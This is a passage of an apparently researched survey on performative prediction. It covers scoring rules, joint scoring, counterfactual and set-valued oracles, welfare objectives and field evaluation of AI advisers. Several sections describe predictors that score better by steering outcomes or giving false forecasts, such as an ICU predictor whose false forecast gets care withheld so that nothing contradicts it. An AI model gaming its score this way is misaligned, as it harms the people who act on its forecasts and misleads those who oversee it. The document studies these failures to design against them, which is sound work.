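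For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one honest forecast exists but a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to the forecast, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never scores best. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and a squared-loss rule, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

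With two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. Every smooth proper rule corresponds to a convex curve G(p), and at the best-scoring forecast p, if it is strictly between 0% and 100%,

forecast − true rate = b × G′(p)/G″(p),

where G′ is the slope of the curve and G″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For squared loss, the ratio G′/G″ is the forecast's margin above 50%, so the coin's error is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential curves instead, which keep the ratio small everywhere. If G is proportional to e^(25p), the ratio is 1/25 and the error falls to one point. The forecast is then 78% and heads comes up 77% of the time.

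The drawback is that this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. A one-point mistake is penalized about 22,000 times as much when the true rate is 90% as when it is 50%, so a model trained on the rule would have little incentive to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a developer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

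An exponential rule also favours some true forecasts over others. In the bank-failure example from Section 3, forecasts of 5% and 95% both come true. The rule above gives the 95% forecast the higher score, while its mirror image would favour the 5% forecast. A developer who chose between the two rules on technical grounds would also be choosing how many banks fail.

A simpler remedy is to hold the outcome fixed while training adjusts the forecast. Repeated retraining already does this. In gradient-based training, the developer blocks the part of the gradient that runs through the forecast's effect on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson analyse this method in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. If training converges, the forecast is true once it is published, and training does not reward the model for choosing one true forecast over another. But chance features such as the starting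 model then determine whether the agency ends up at 5% or 95%. An outer loop like the one described in the previous section can also restore the reward for steering.

### Setting two predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Retraining never settles, because a forecast of 90% brings extra care and 20% die, so the next forecast is 20%, the patients lose the extra care, and the death rate returns to 90%. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is exactly 70%, which is just too low to bring extra care, so 90% of these patients die and the squared loss is 0.13. Any forecast high enough to bring extra care has a loss of at least 0.41.

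The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and then choose whether to give the care. The forecasts would then affect the outcome only through that choice. But a single predictor optimized only for its score can do better with a false forecast. If both forecasts are accurate, the patients get extra care and the predictor's expected squared loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it forecasts that more than 90% would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. No patient gets the extra care, so no data contradict the false forecast. Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for one predictor if the hospital always takes the option that looks best.

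Hudson's solution uses two predictors and scores each by how much it beats the other. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither improves its score by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome. Suppose one predictor forecasts that 95% would die with extra care and the other correctly forecasts 20%. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each option, so it gives the care. The first predictor's loss is higher than the second's by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56. If both forecast 95%, either can gain the same amount by switching to 20%. Hudson proves that the hospital gets its preferred option in every equilibrium, and that only scoring rules with this zero-sum form can achieve this.

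In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let training reward predictors for influencing the decision. Ordinary training made forecasts better for the chosen action but worse across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided both problems and could also remove steering that a model had already learned.

The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information. If one has more, it can gain by steering the decision towards options that its rival predicts poorly. The method also needs a decision-maker with a clear list of options. A hospital has such a list, but the thousands of drivers who read a traffic forecast each make their own choice. If the options are broad, a prediction can still change the outcome of the chosen option. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only about restaurants may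 order a cheaper dish because the predictor forecasts a disappointing meal.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An *oracle*, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which never receives a reward for an answer that people have read. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the score is zero. The system therefore scores best by giving the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer, and it gets no reward for manipulating readers.

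The test used 26 fictional companies. When the system hid its forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When investors saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would earn 6 with the forecast hidden gets a published forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

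Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that answers predicting what would happen if they stayed hidden describe the wrong world, since anyone who reads one knows it was not hidden. The objection is strong when the question is about a company's profits but weak when the answer is meant as a warning. For example, a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know who would deteriorate without treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about asking an oracle for future risks, where the best answers are those that people prevent from coming true. The design in that paper hides answers only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning, so real users always receive them.

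A forecast of what would happen without the system can also stay the same when the developer re-estimates it after deployment. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows this in one setting, but also shows that such a forecast doesn't minimize performative risk. The developer has to use data from before deployment as well, because data from treated patients alone would understate the risk they faced without treatment.

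A system that hides 1% of its answers and trains only on those gets no training signal from the other 99%. The hidden cases also need real outcomes, so a developer who asks whether a treatment works must give the treatment while hiding the forecast. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein add, in a post on the Alignment Forum, that staff whose answer is hidden will probably ask again in other words. The outcome used for scoring is then affected by an answer that people did read.

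They also describe two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people will read the other's. Hiding one answer makes little difference when people can get nearly the same answer from the other oracle. In the coin example, each oracle would forecast the heads rate that results from the other's forecast, and both would arrive at 76.7%, the stable forecast.

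Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers and lets people read the one it picks. It suits questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If the question is which share will rise most, naming a share could be enough to make it rise most.

### Choosing among answers that would all come true

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and any of the forecasts 10%, 80% and 90% would be accurate if given, so the adviser can't choose between them on honesty alone.

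Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take this choice away from the trained model. In their design, nothing that happens after deployment may affect the current round of training, including which saved version of the model is chosen. The model learns to predict what would happen if the system published a given number. Separate code then looks for a number that the model would still predict if that number were published. If there are several, the code chooses by written rules that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the least predicted harm. If there are none, it can publish the number that comes closest to meeting the condition.

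This makes the choice visible, but it requires a model that can predict how people would respond to forecasts that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the model to do this by adding small artificial cases to the training data. Their paper sets out requirements and a conditional safety proof but doesn't test a working system. The proof covers harm that requires many coordinated errors, but it doesn't cover harm from accidental errors.

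Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The set has to be *self-consistent*, meaning that it contains every probability that could result from readers acting on any part of it, and nothing else. Several sets may qualify, but there is always a smallest one, which the oracle reports. If the answer has to be a single range, it often runs from the probability with no forecast to the one reached by repeatedly asking what probability the last answer would produce. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the probability, small changes in the forecast have small effects, and the response to a range always lies within the responses to the numbers in it.

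For the coin, the sequence is 70%, 75%, 76.25% and so on, approaching 76.7%, so the answer is "70% to 76.7%". A reader who acts on any number in that range produces a heads rate between 75% and 76.7%.

The startup case is harder. Heitzig puts the startup's chance of success at 40% if the oracle gives no answer. Forecasts below 80% lead down towards 10%, so under the same conditions the range would be 10% to 40%, which leaves out both optimistic forecasts. A version that includes every forecast that would come true gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. The designer has to choose between these versions in advance, and so still has some discretion, though the oracle has none.

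Ranges can also be wide for self-defeating predictions. In the watch-time example from Section 2 with b at −0.6, the range would be 4 to 10 minutes if people responded to its midpoint, although the stable prediction is 6.25 minutes. Heitzig also leaves open how to estimate people's responses to ranges the oracle has never announced.

### Aiming at welfare directly

On Braess's network, accurate forecasts lead to 80-minute trips for everyone. An app trained to minimize the average trip time would send only 500 of the 4,000 drivers over the link.

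The app can find this pattern by adding to each road's travel time the total delay that one more driver would cause the others. On a narrow road with x drivers, the travel time and the added delay are each x/100 minutes. In the best pattern, each narrow road carries 2,250 drivers, so the sum is 22.5 + 22.5 = 45 minutes, the same as for a wide road. Every route then totals 90 minutes, and moving a driver to another route would not reduce the drivers' total travel time. Google's ten-city experiment used a simpler version, with penalties on selected congested roads.

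Such an app needs estimates of how each road responds to traffic and how many drivers will follow its advice. Its designers also have to choose what it tells drivers. The link takes 45 minutes and the old routes take 67.5. The app could show those times and openly steer most drivers to an old route by recommending it. Or it could give a false forecast by presenting 90 minutes, which includes the delay a driver causes others, as the driver's own travel time.

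Open steering can be fair. If drivers took turns on the link, each would use it one day in eight and average 64.7 minutes, about 15 minutes less than when everyone uses it. But on the other seven days, each driver could save more than 22 minutes by ignoring the advice. If half the drivers did so, or switched to a rival app that always recommended the link, the link would take 60 minutes and the old routes 75, so the drivers who cooperated would have slower trips.

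The main argument for including welfare in the training objective is that an adviser whose predictions people act on influences them whatever its objective. The hospital's accuracy-trained model would let 90% of its patients die because their deaths are easier to predict. The model isn't neutral just because nobody chose that outcome. When several forecasts would each come true if made, as with the banks, a developer can choose the one with the fewest bank failures without misleading anyone.

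The objection is that a welfare objective permits any message that improves welfare, even a false one. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) uses the name "strategy of manipulation" for the view that forecasters need not worry much about the damage to accuracy and can judge predictions by their ethical consequences. It discusses whether an economist who foresees a bank run should keep quiet or warn the public. Suppose a bank is so weak that it has at least a 40% chance of failing whatever the forecast. An agency trained to minimize failures might still publish a 5% chance, and depositors who trusted that forecast could lose their savings.

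The designer also decides whose welfare counts and how to measure it. Average travel time leaves out the residents of a street that receives diverted traffic. A company may measure welfare by user ratings, which can reward the steering the objective was supposed to prevent. False forecasts may also stop working once people learn what they are for, as the simulations by Góis and colleagues in Section 3 suggest.

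These objections apply most strongly to forecasts. They apply less to a recommendation shown next to accurate times, because a driver can see how much time following it would add and refuse. They apply least to a choice among forecasts that would all come true, provided the developer publishes the rule for choosing.

### Matching the objective to the situation

| Situation | Suitable objective | What the developer needs | Main way it fails |
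|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on the number as their own chance, as with a loan or diagnosis | Stability, with a calibration check | Data from the deployed model | Settles on a true forecast of a bad outcome |
| The loss is the operator's real cost, as in ordering stock | Lowest performative risk | An estimate of the distribution map, usually from experiments | Pushes outcomes to extremes and misstates them |
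| A forecaster may plan for its own score on a yes-or-no question | A scoring rule with an exponential curve | A limit on the forecaster's influence | Little care where the stakes are low; favours some true forecasts |
| One decision-maker picks from a list, as in choosing treatment | Forecasts for each option, with joint scoring | Two predictors with the same information | Steering returns if one knows more or the options are too broad |
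| A warning should prevent what it predicts | What would happen without the forecast | Hidden answers or untreated cases | Wrong about what happens once people read it |
| Several public forecasts would come true | A published rule for choosing one, or a self-consistent range | People's responses to forecasts not yet made | A poor model of those responses, or a range too wide to use |
| Users share something limited, such as roads | Welfare for the recommendation, accuracy for the times shown | The effect of each user on the others, and the adoption rate | Users defect, or the designer leaves out the people who bear the cost |

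## Evaluating an adviser before and after deployment

After choosing a training objective, a developer still has to find out whether people do better with the adviser than without it. Many organizations check only whether the model is still accurate after launch. A medical model can pass this check more easily because its use has caused deaths.

### Better accuracy and more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond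 better to radiotherapy, so the treatment was helping the patients who lost it.

Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, with these survival rates:

| Tumour | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with good forecasts get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% |
| Fast | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |

The usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors is the *AUC*, short for "area under the ROC curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When a model makes only two different forecasts,

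AUC = ½ × (share of survivors with the good forecast + share of deaths with the bad forecast).

Before the hospital used the model, 50 in 100 patients survived, 30 of them with slow tumours, and 50 died, 30 of them with fast tumours. The AUC was ½ × (30/50 + 30/50) = 0.60. Now 40 survive, 30 of them with slow tumours, and 60 die, 40 of them with fast tumours. The AUC is ½ × (30/40 + 40/60) = 0.71. The model ranks patients as before, but the AUC is higher because ten more in every hundred patients die, all with fast tumours, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

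The example is hypothetical, but doctors treating small cell lung cancer do use prognostic scores partly to avoid burdensome treatment for patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose even when treatment effects were not extreme.

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model that helps. Suppose a model divides a clinic's patients into a high-risk half and a low-risk half. Without treatment, 40% of the high-risk half and 10% of the low-risk half have heart attacks. The clinic then treats the high-risk half, and their rate falls to 15%. Heart attacks drop by half, from 25% of patients to 12.5%, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56. A team that monitored only the AUC might remove the model.

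Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| The model predicts | Treatment before | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome | Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome | Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Nobody | Patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
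| A good outcome | Everyone | Patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and that they now treat exactly one group. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the outcome is uncertain in both groups. Real models rarely meet these conditions, because most give many different forecasts and are introduced where doctors already treat some patients and not others. So a hospital usually can't use the table to tell whether its model helps or harms patients, but the table does show that a higher AUC isn't always a good sign.

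### What calibration adds

Calibration reveals the change in the radiotherapy example, at least at first. The model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which matched the old records, but only 20% of these patients now survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its use hasn't changed the outcome it predicts. Each group's forecast equals its outcome rate both before and after deployment, so the rate hasn't changed. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or the treatment makes no difference to that outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

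That conclusion is too strong if other outcomes matter. If the hospital gave radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours, survival would stay at 60% and 40%, so the model would remain calibrated. But half the patients would avoid the side effects without any loss of survival. This is the best policy in the example, and neither calibration nor the AUC would distinguish it from treating everyone.

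If the hospital retrains its model on the new records, it also loses the warning, because the forecast for fast tumours falls from 40% to 20% and the new model is calibrated. The new model's AUC is 0.71, and the hospital continues to withhold the treatment. An auditor who examined only the current model and its data would find nothing wrong.

Separate forecasts with and without radiotherapy, like those for the intensive care unit in Section 8, would have avoided the mistake. But the hospital had treated everyone, so its own records can't be used to forecast outcomes without radiotherapy. The evidence on untreated patients has to come from elsewhere, preferably from a trial.

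Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from American and European medicines regulators and found that it recommended monitoring after deployment but focused on predictive performance. The researchers recommend monitoring patients' outcomes and changes in treatment as well. Evaluators who simply compare outcomes before and after launch can mistake a general trend or another new policy for the model's effect. The researchers prefer a *cluster randomized trial*, in which evaluators give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

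### Why randomizing individual users misleads

Most online services randomize individual users instead of groups. This gives the wrong answer when one user's choice affects another's result. On the two roads in Section 6, for example, a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road.

Suppose 60% of drivers are on one road and 40% on the other, so trips take 68 and 52 minutes respectively, for an average of 61.6. An app then picks 10% of drivers at random and sends them all to the emptier road. 60% of them were on the crowded road, so the split becomes 54 to 46. The advised drivers now take 56.8 minutes. The others average 60.6, because most of them are still on the more crowded road. The test shows that advice makes a trip about 3.8 minutes faster.

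If every driver saved 3.8 minutes, the average trip would take 57.8 minutes, which is impossible because the lowest possible average is 60. When the app sends everyone to the same road, every trip takes 100 minutes.

| Share of drivers advised | Advised drivers (minutes) | Other drivers | Gap shown by the test | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 61.6 | – | 61.6 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 faster | 60.3 |
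| 25% | 64.0 | 59.2 | 4.8 slower | 60.4 |
| 50% | 76.0 | 56.8 | 19.2 slower | 66.4 |
| 100% | 100.0 | – | – | 100.0 |

The test can be wrong in either direction. With 10% of drivers advised, it makes a full launch look good when it would be harmful. With 25% advised, it makes the advice look harmful, even though the average trip is shorter than with no advice.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, separate three quantities that such a test mixes together. The *average treatment effect* is the gap between treated and untreated users at a given adoption rate. The *spillover* is the change in untreated users' results compared with a world where nobody gets the treatment. The *total treatment effect* is the difference between treating everyone and treating nobody. In the road example, the average treatment effect at 10% adoption is a saving of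 3.8 minutes and the spillover is a saving of 1 minute, but the total treatment effect is a loss of 38.4 minutes.

The same problem appeared in tests of a cap that Netflix put on video quality during the pandemic to reduce internet congestion. Spang and colleagues compared two similar, congested links to the same internet provider, applying the cap to 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. On each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower download speeds than uncapped ones, so either test alone would suggest that the cap reduced speeds. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link were 12% faster than uncapped sessions on the other link. Capping most sessions had relieved congestion for everyone on that link, including the uncapped sessions, which were 16% faster than uncapped sessions on the other link.

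The wrong result at 95% shows the risk when companies launch a feature for almost everyone and keep a few users without it as a comparison. Those few still share roads or network links with everyone else, so their results don't show what would happen if nobody had the feature.

Gradual rollouts can help, because each step is a test at a different adoption rate. If results change for users without the feature as adoption rises, users are probably affecting one another. But weekends, holidays and other product changes can produce similar patterns. A team may also stop a rollout because the early steps look bad, even if a full launch would help.

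### When one test period affects the next

A switchback test, like Google's in ten cities, avoids comparing users who share the same roads, but it is vulnerable to *carryover*, where the effects of one period last into the next.

Suppose an adviser eventually saves people 10 minutes a trip, but they take time to adjust. Each day, the saving moves halfway to 10 minutes if the adviser is on, or halfway to zero if it is off. With daily alternation, the saving settles at 6.7 minutes on days with the adviser and 3.3 on days without it. The measured difference is therefore 3.3 minutes, a third of the eventual effect. Alternating by week raises the measured difference to 7.2 minutes, and discarding the first three days of each week raises it to 9.4.

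Longer periods yield fewer observations, because people within a period share the same conditions and so each period counts as roughly one observation. Twelve weeks contain 84 daily periods but only 12 weekly ones. Spang and colleagues suggest starting with daily periods for network software, where most effects fade quickly. An adviser that changes people's habits or credit histories needs much longer periods, so comparing separate regions is probably better.

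Carryover can also exaggerate an effect. If an app's congestion warnings lead people to postpone trips until the next day, the days with the app look better partly because the postponed trips add traffic to the days without it.

Retraining can also cause carryover. If the model learns from both kinds of day, data collected under each version affect the other version. The developer can freeze the model during the test, which measures only that model, or retrain a separate copy for each group of regions, which measures the whole retraining process.

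### Measuring influence directly

A developer may also want to know how strongly an adviser can change people's behavior, whether or not the change is good. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data, such as their weekly watch time, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the size of the change. Because P is a maximum, testing any one action gives a lower bound on P.

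Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out in performative power. If a new recommender makes half its users watch 10 minutes more and the other half 10 minutes less, average watch time stays the same, but performative power is at least 10 minutes. A trial that compared only averages would find no effect. Separate results for different kinds of user could reveal some of these changes.

Hardt and colleagues prove that when a firm's performative power is low, a model trained on current data has nearly as low a performative risk as one that also accounts for people's responses. When that power is high, the firm may gain a lot by steering people. In their model, a firm has the most power when it is a monopoly and can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces this power, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can have none.

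In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of influence in web search without help from the search companies. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before displaying them. The extension could swap the top results or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but it added nothing. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

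Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The effect was larger when an advertisement or shopping box also appeared. On searches that normally include a shopping box, adding such elements and moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%.

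Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so all the rankings were close to performatively stable. A search engine's click data alone would therefore support any of them. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were put first. Comparing results in the same position separates their quality from the effect of position.

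To estimate Google's influence on a website, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiply Google's influence on searchers by the share of the site's visitors who come through search. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and a change in layout would remove about 53% of them. Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Even an adviser with strong influence over its users would therefore have little effect on a business that gets few customers through it.

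The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. The method also assumes that one search doesn't affect how a person responds to the next. Lasting damage to the quality of results would break this assumption, which is why the European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week. Randomizing each search was reasonable here because one person's click doesn't slow down anyone else's search, but the same design would fail for route advice, where one driver's choice can slow down other drivers.

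### Confidence intervals when errors feed back

A standard confidence interval assumes that the latest data are a fresh sample from a fixed source. But in a retraining loop, an error in one model changes the data used to train the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how to account for this dependence in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*.

For squared loss and a model that is a single number, their result is simple. Let σ² be the variance that sampling adds in each round. The error from the previous model also carries over, multiplied by b, so

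V(t+1) = b² × V(t) + σ².

After many rounds, V approaches σ²/(1 − b²), and a correct interval is 1/√(1 − b²) times as wide as the standard one. At the invented bank, where b is 0.3, the correct interval is about 5% wider. If b is 0.9, it is 2.3 times as wide, and a standard "95%" interval contains the right value only about 61% of the time. A developer can roughly estimate the correction from the two-retraining estimate of b in Section 2.

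Gao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lender whose high interest rates drive away safer borrowers. With strong feedback, a 95% interval based on the first retraining contained the stable model in only 4.43% of runs. The interval contained the best model for the original data 95% of the time, but that model was far from the stable one.

After 20 retrainings, most of that problem had gone. Standard intervals now contained the stable model in 92.1% of runs, and corrected intervals did in 96.6%. For the model that retraining would have reached by that round with unlimited data, the figures were 88.8% and 94.7%. The correction made little difference in three simulations with weaker feedback, including one in which a language model system learned which questions needed a slower answer. Intervals from the first retraining still missed the stable model in 15% to 20% of runs.

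The method needs an estimate of how the data change when the model changes. Unless the developer already knows this, they have to deploy a slightly altered version of the model for each parameter and collect data from each version. This is feasible for a small scorecard but not for a large neural network. The method also assumes a well-behaved loss function, feedback weak enough for retraining to converge, and independent cases. Drivers on the same road aren't independent, so a test of route advice should base its confidence intervals on differences between cities or periods.

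### A protocol for an AI adviser

1. **Choose outcomes that the model doesn't define.** Before the test, list what matters to the people affected and decide who will record it. For the radiotherapy model, this includes side effects as well as survival. How many people follow the advice is a poor substitute. In a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice, but that the advice did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the researchers asked again after two weeks, and that about 60% followed the advice even on severe personal problems with high stakes.

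2. **Run the model silently.** Record its forecasts without showing them to anyone who could act on them. This measures accuracy when the model has no influence and provides a baseline for later. If users share something limited, test simulated populations too, as in Section 6.

3. **Include a no-advice group.** Randomly assign whole hospitals, regions or periods, and leave some without the adviser. People there should do whatever they would normally do, which may include using a rival product. Comparing two versions of an adviser can show which is better, but not whether either is better than nothing.

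4. **Test several adoption rates.** For example, assign some towns to 0%, others to 10%, 50% and 100%, and choose users at random within each town. Differences within a town show the benefit to each user, and differences between towns show the effect on everyone. If 100% is too risky, increase the rate in steps and avoid assuming that the trend will continue.

5. **Measure people who don't use the adviser.** Compare non-users in towns with high adoption to people in towns with none. Include those who never had a choice, such as residents of a street that receives diverted traffic or applicants whom a lender rejects.

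6. **Repeat the comparison after each retraining.** Keep some places without the adviser after launch, and compare outcomes there with outcomes elsewhere. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model passes every accuracy check, but hospitals without it would still have 50% survival instead of 40%. Changing which places go without the adviser spreads the burden, provided each change leaves time for carryover to fade.

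7. **Set conditions for withdrawal in advance.** State which outcome, how large a difference and how much certainty will trigger a pause, and who can order it. When the possible harm is death, it makes sense to pause once harm is likely, without waiting for the usual standard of statistical proof. A fall in accuracy should trigger an investigation, because it may be a sign that the adviser is working. Set a separate limit for harm to non-users, so that gains for users can't hide it.

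The developer also needs a plan for what replaces the adviser. Restoring an earlier model may not restore earlier results, because people's behavior may have changed in the meantime. For example, many drivers who learned a shortcut from an app will keep using it after the app stops recommending it.

### Cost, ethics and who can run the tests

Randomizing groups is expensive because people in one group tend to have similar outcomes. A standard formula gives the number of independent patients that a trial is worth:

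effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where N is the total number of patients, m is the number in each hospital, and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a hospital. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients in each and ρ at 0.02, the trial's 10,000 patients are worth about 910. That is enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 70 hospitals of that size. Adding patients to the original 20 wouldn't help much, since the effective number can never exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000.

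A trial on this scale makes sense for a model that decides who gets cancer treatment. For a low-stakes adviser, a few switchback periods and a check on non-users may be enough. The effort required also depends on what the organization already records. Hospitals track survival, but a chatbot company would have to survey its users about their well-being, and would find it even harder to reach the people around them.

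Until someone has shown that the adviser helps, there is little basis for the usual objection that a no-advice group is denied something useful. The radiotherapy example shows that people can be better off without a model. If there is already good evidence of benefit, the developer can introduce the adviser everywhere in stages and randomize the order in which places receive it.

A patient can consent to take part in a trial, but residents can't individually opt out of a test that sends traffic down their street. Their city could consent on their behalf, publish the plan and have the power to stop the test. Tests that deliberately vary predictions need similar care. A lender that wants to measure b could charge some borrowers less than usual instead of charging others more, though borrowers may respond differently to lower rates than to higher ones.

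Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that predictions that shape outcomes give developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers new responsibilities, which have received little attention. In evaluation, each party's responsibilities depend partly on what it can control. Only the developer can freeze a model, retrain separate copies or set the adoption rate in a whole city. But the developer has a commercial interest in the result, so someone else should hold the outcome data and the list of conditions for withdrawing the model. A hospital or school that buys a model can randomize access among its own staff without the developer's help.

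Outside researchers can run some experiments without the developer's help. The search study needed only a browser extension and volunteers, and *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) gives practical instructions for similar experiments on social media. Researchers can use such extensions to change what each volunteer sees, but not to measure what happens when millions of people see the same thing. Measuring that would require a regulator to make the developer run the test or share its data.
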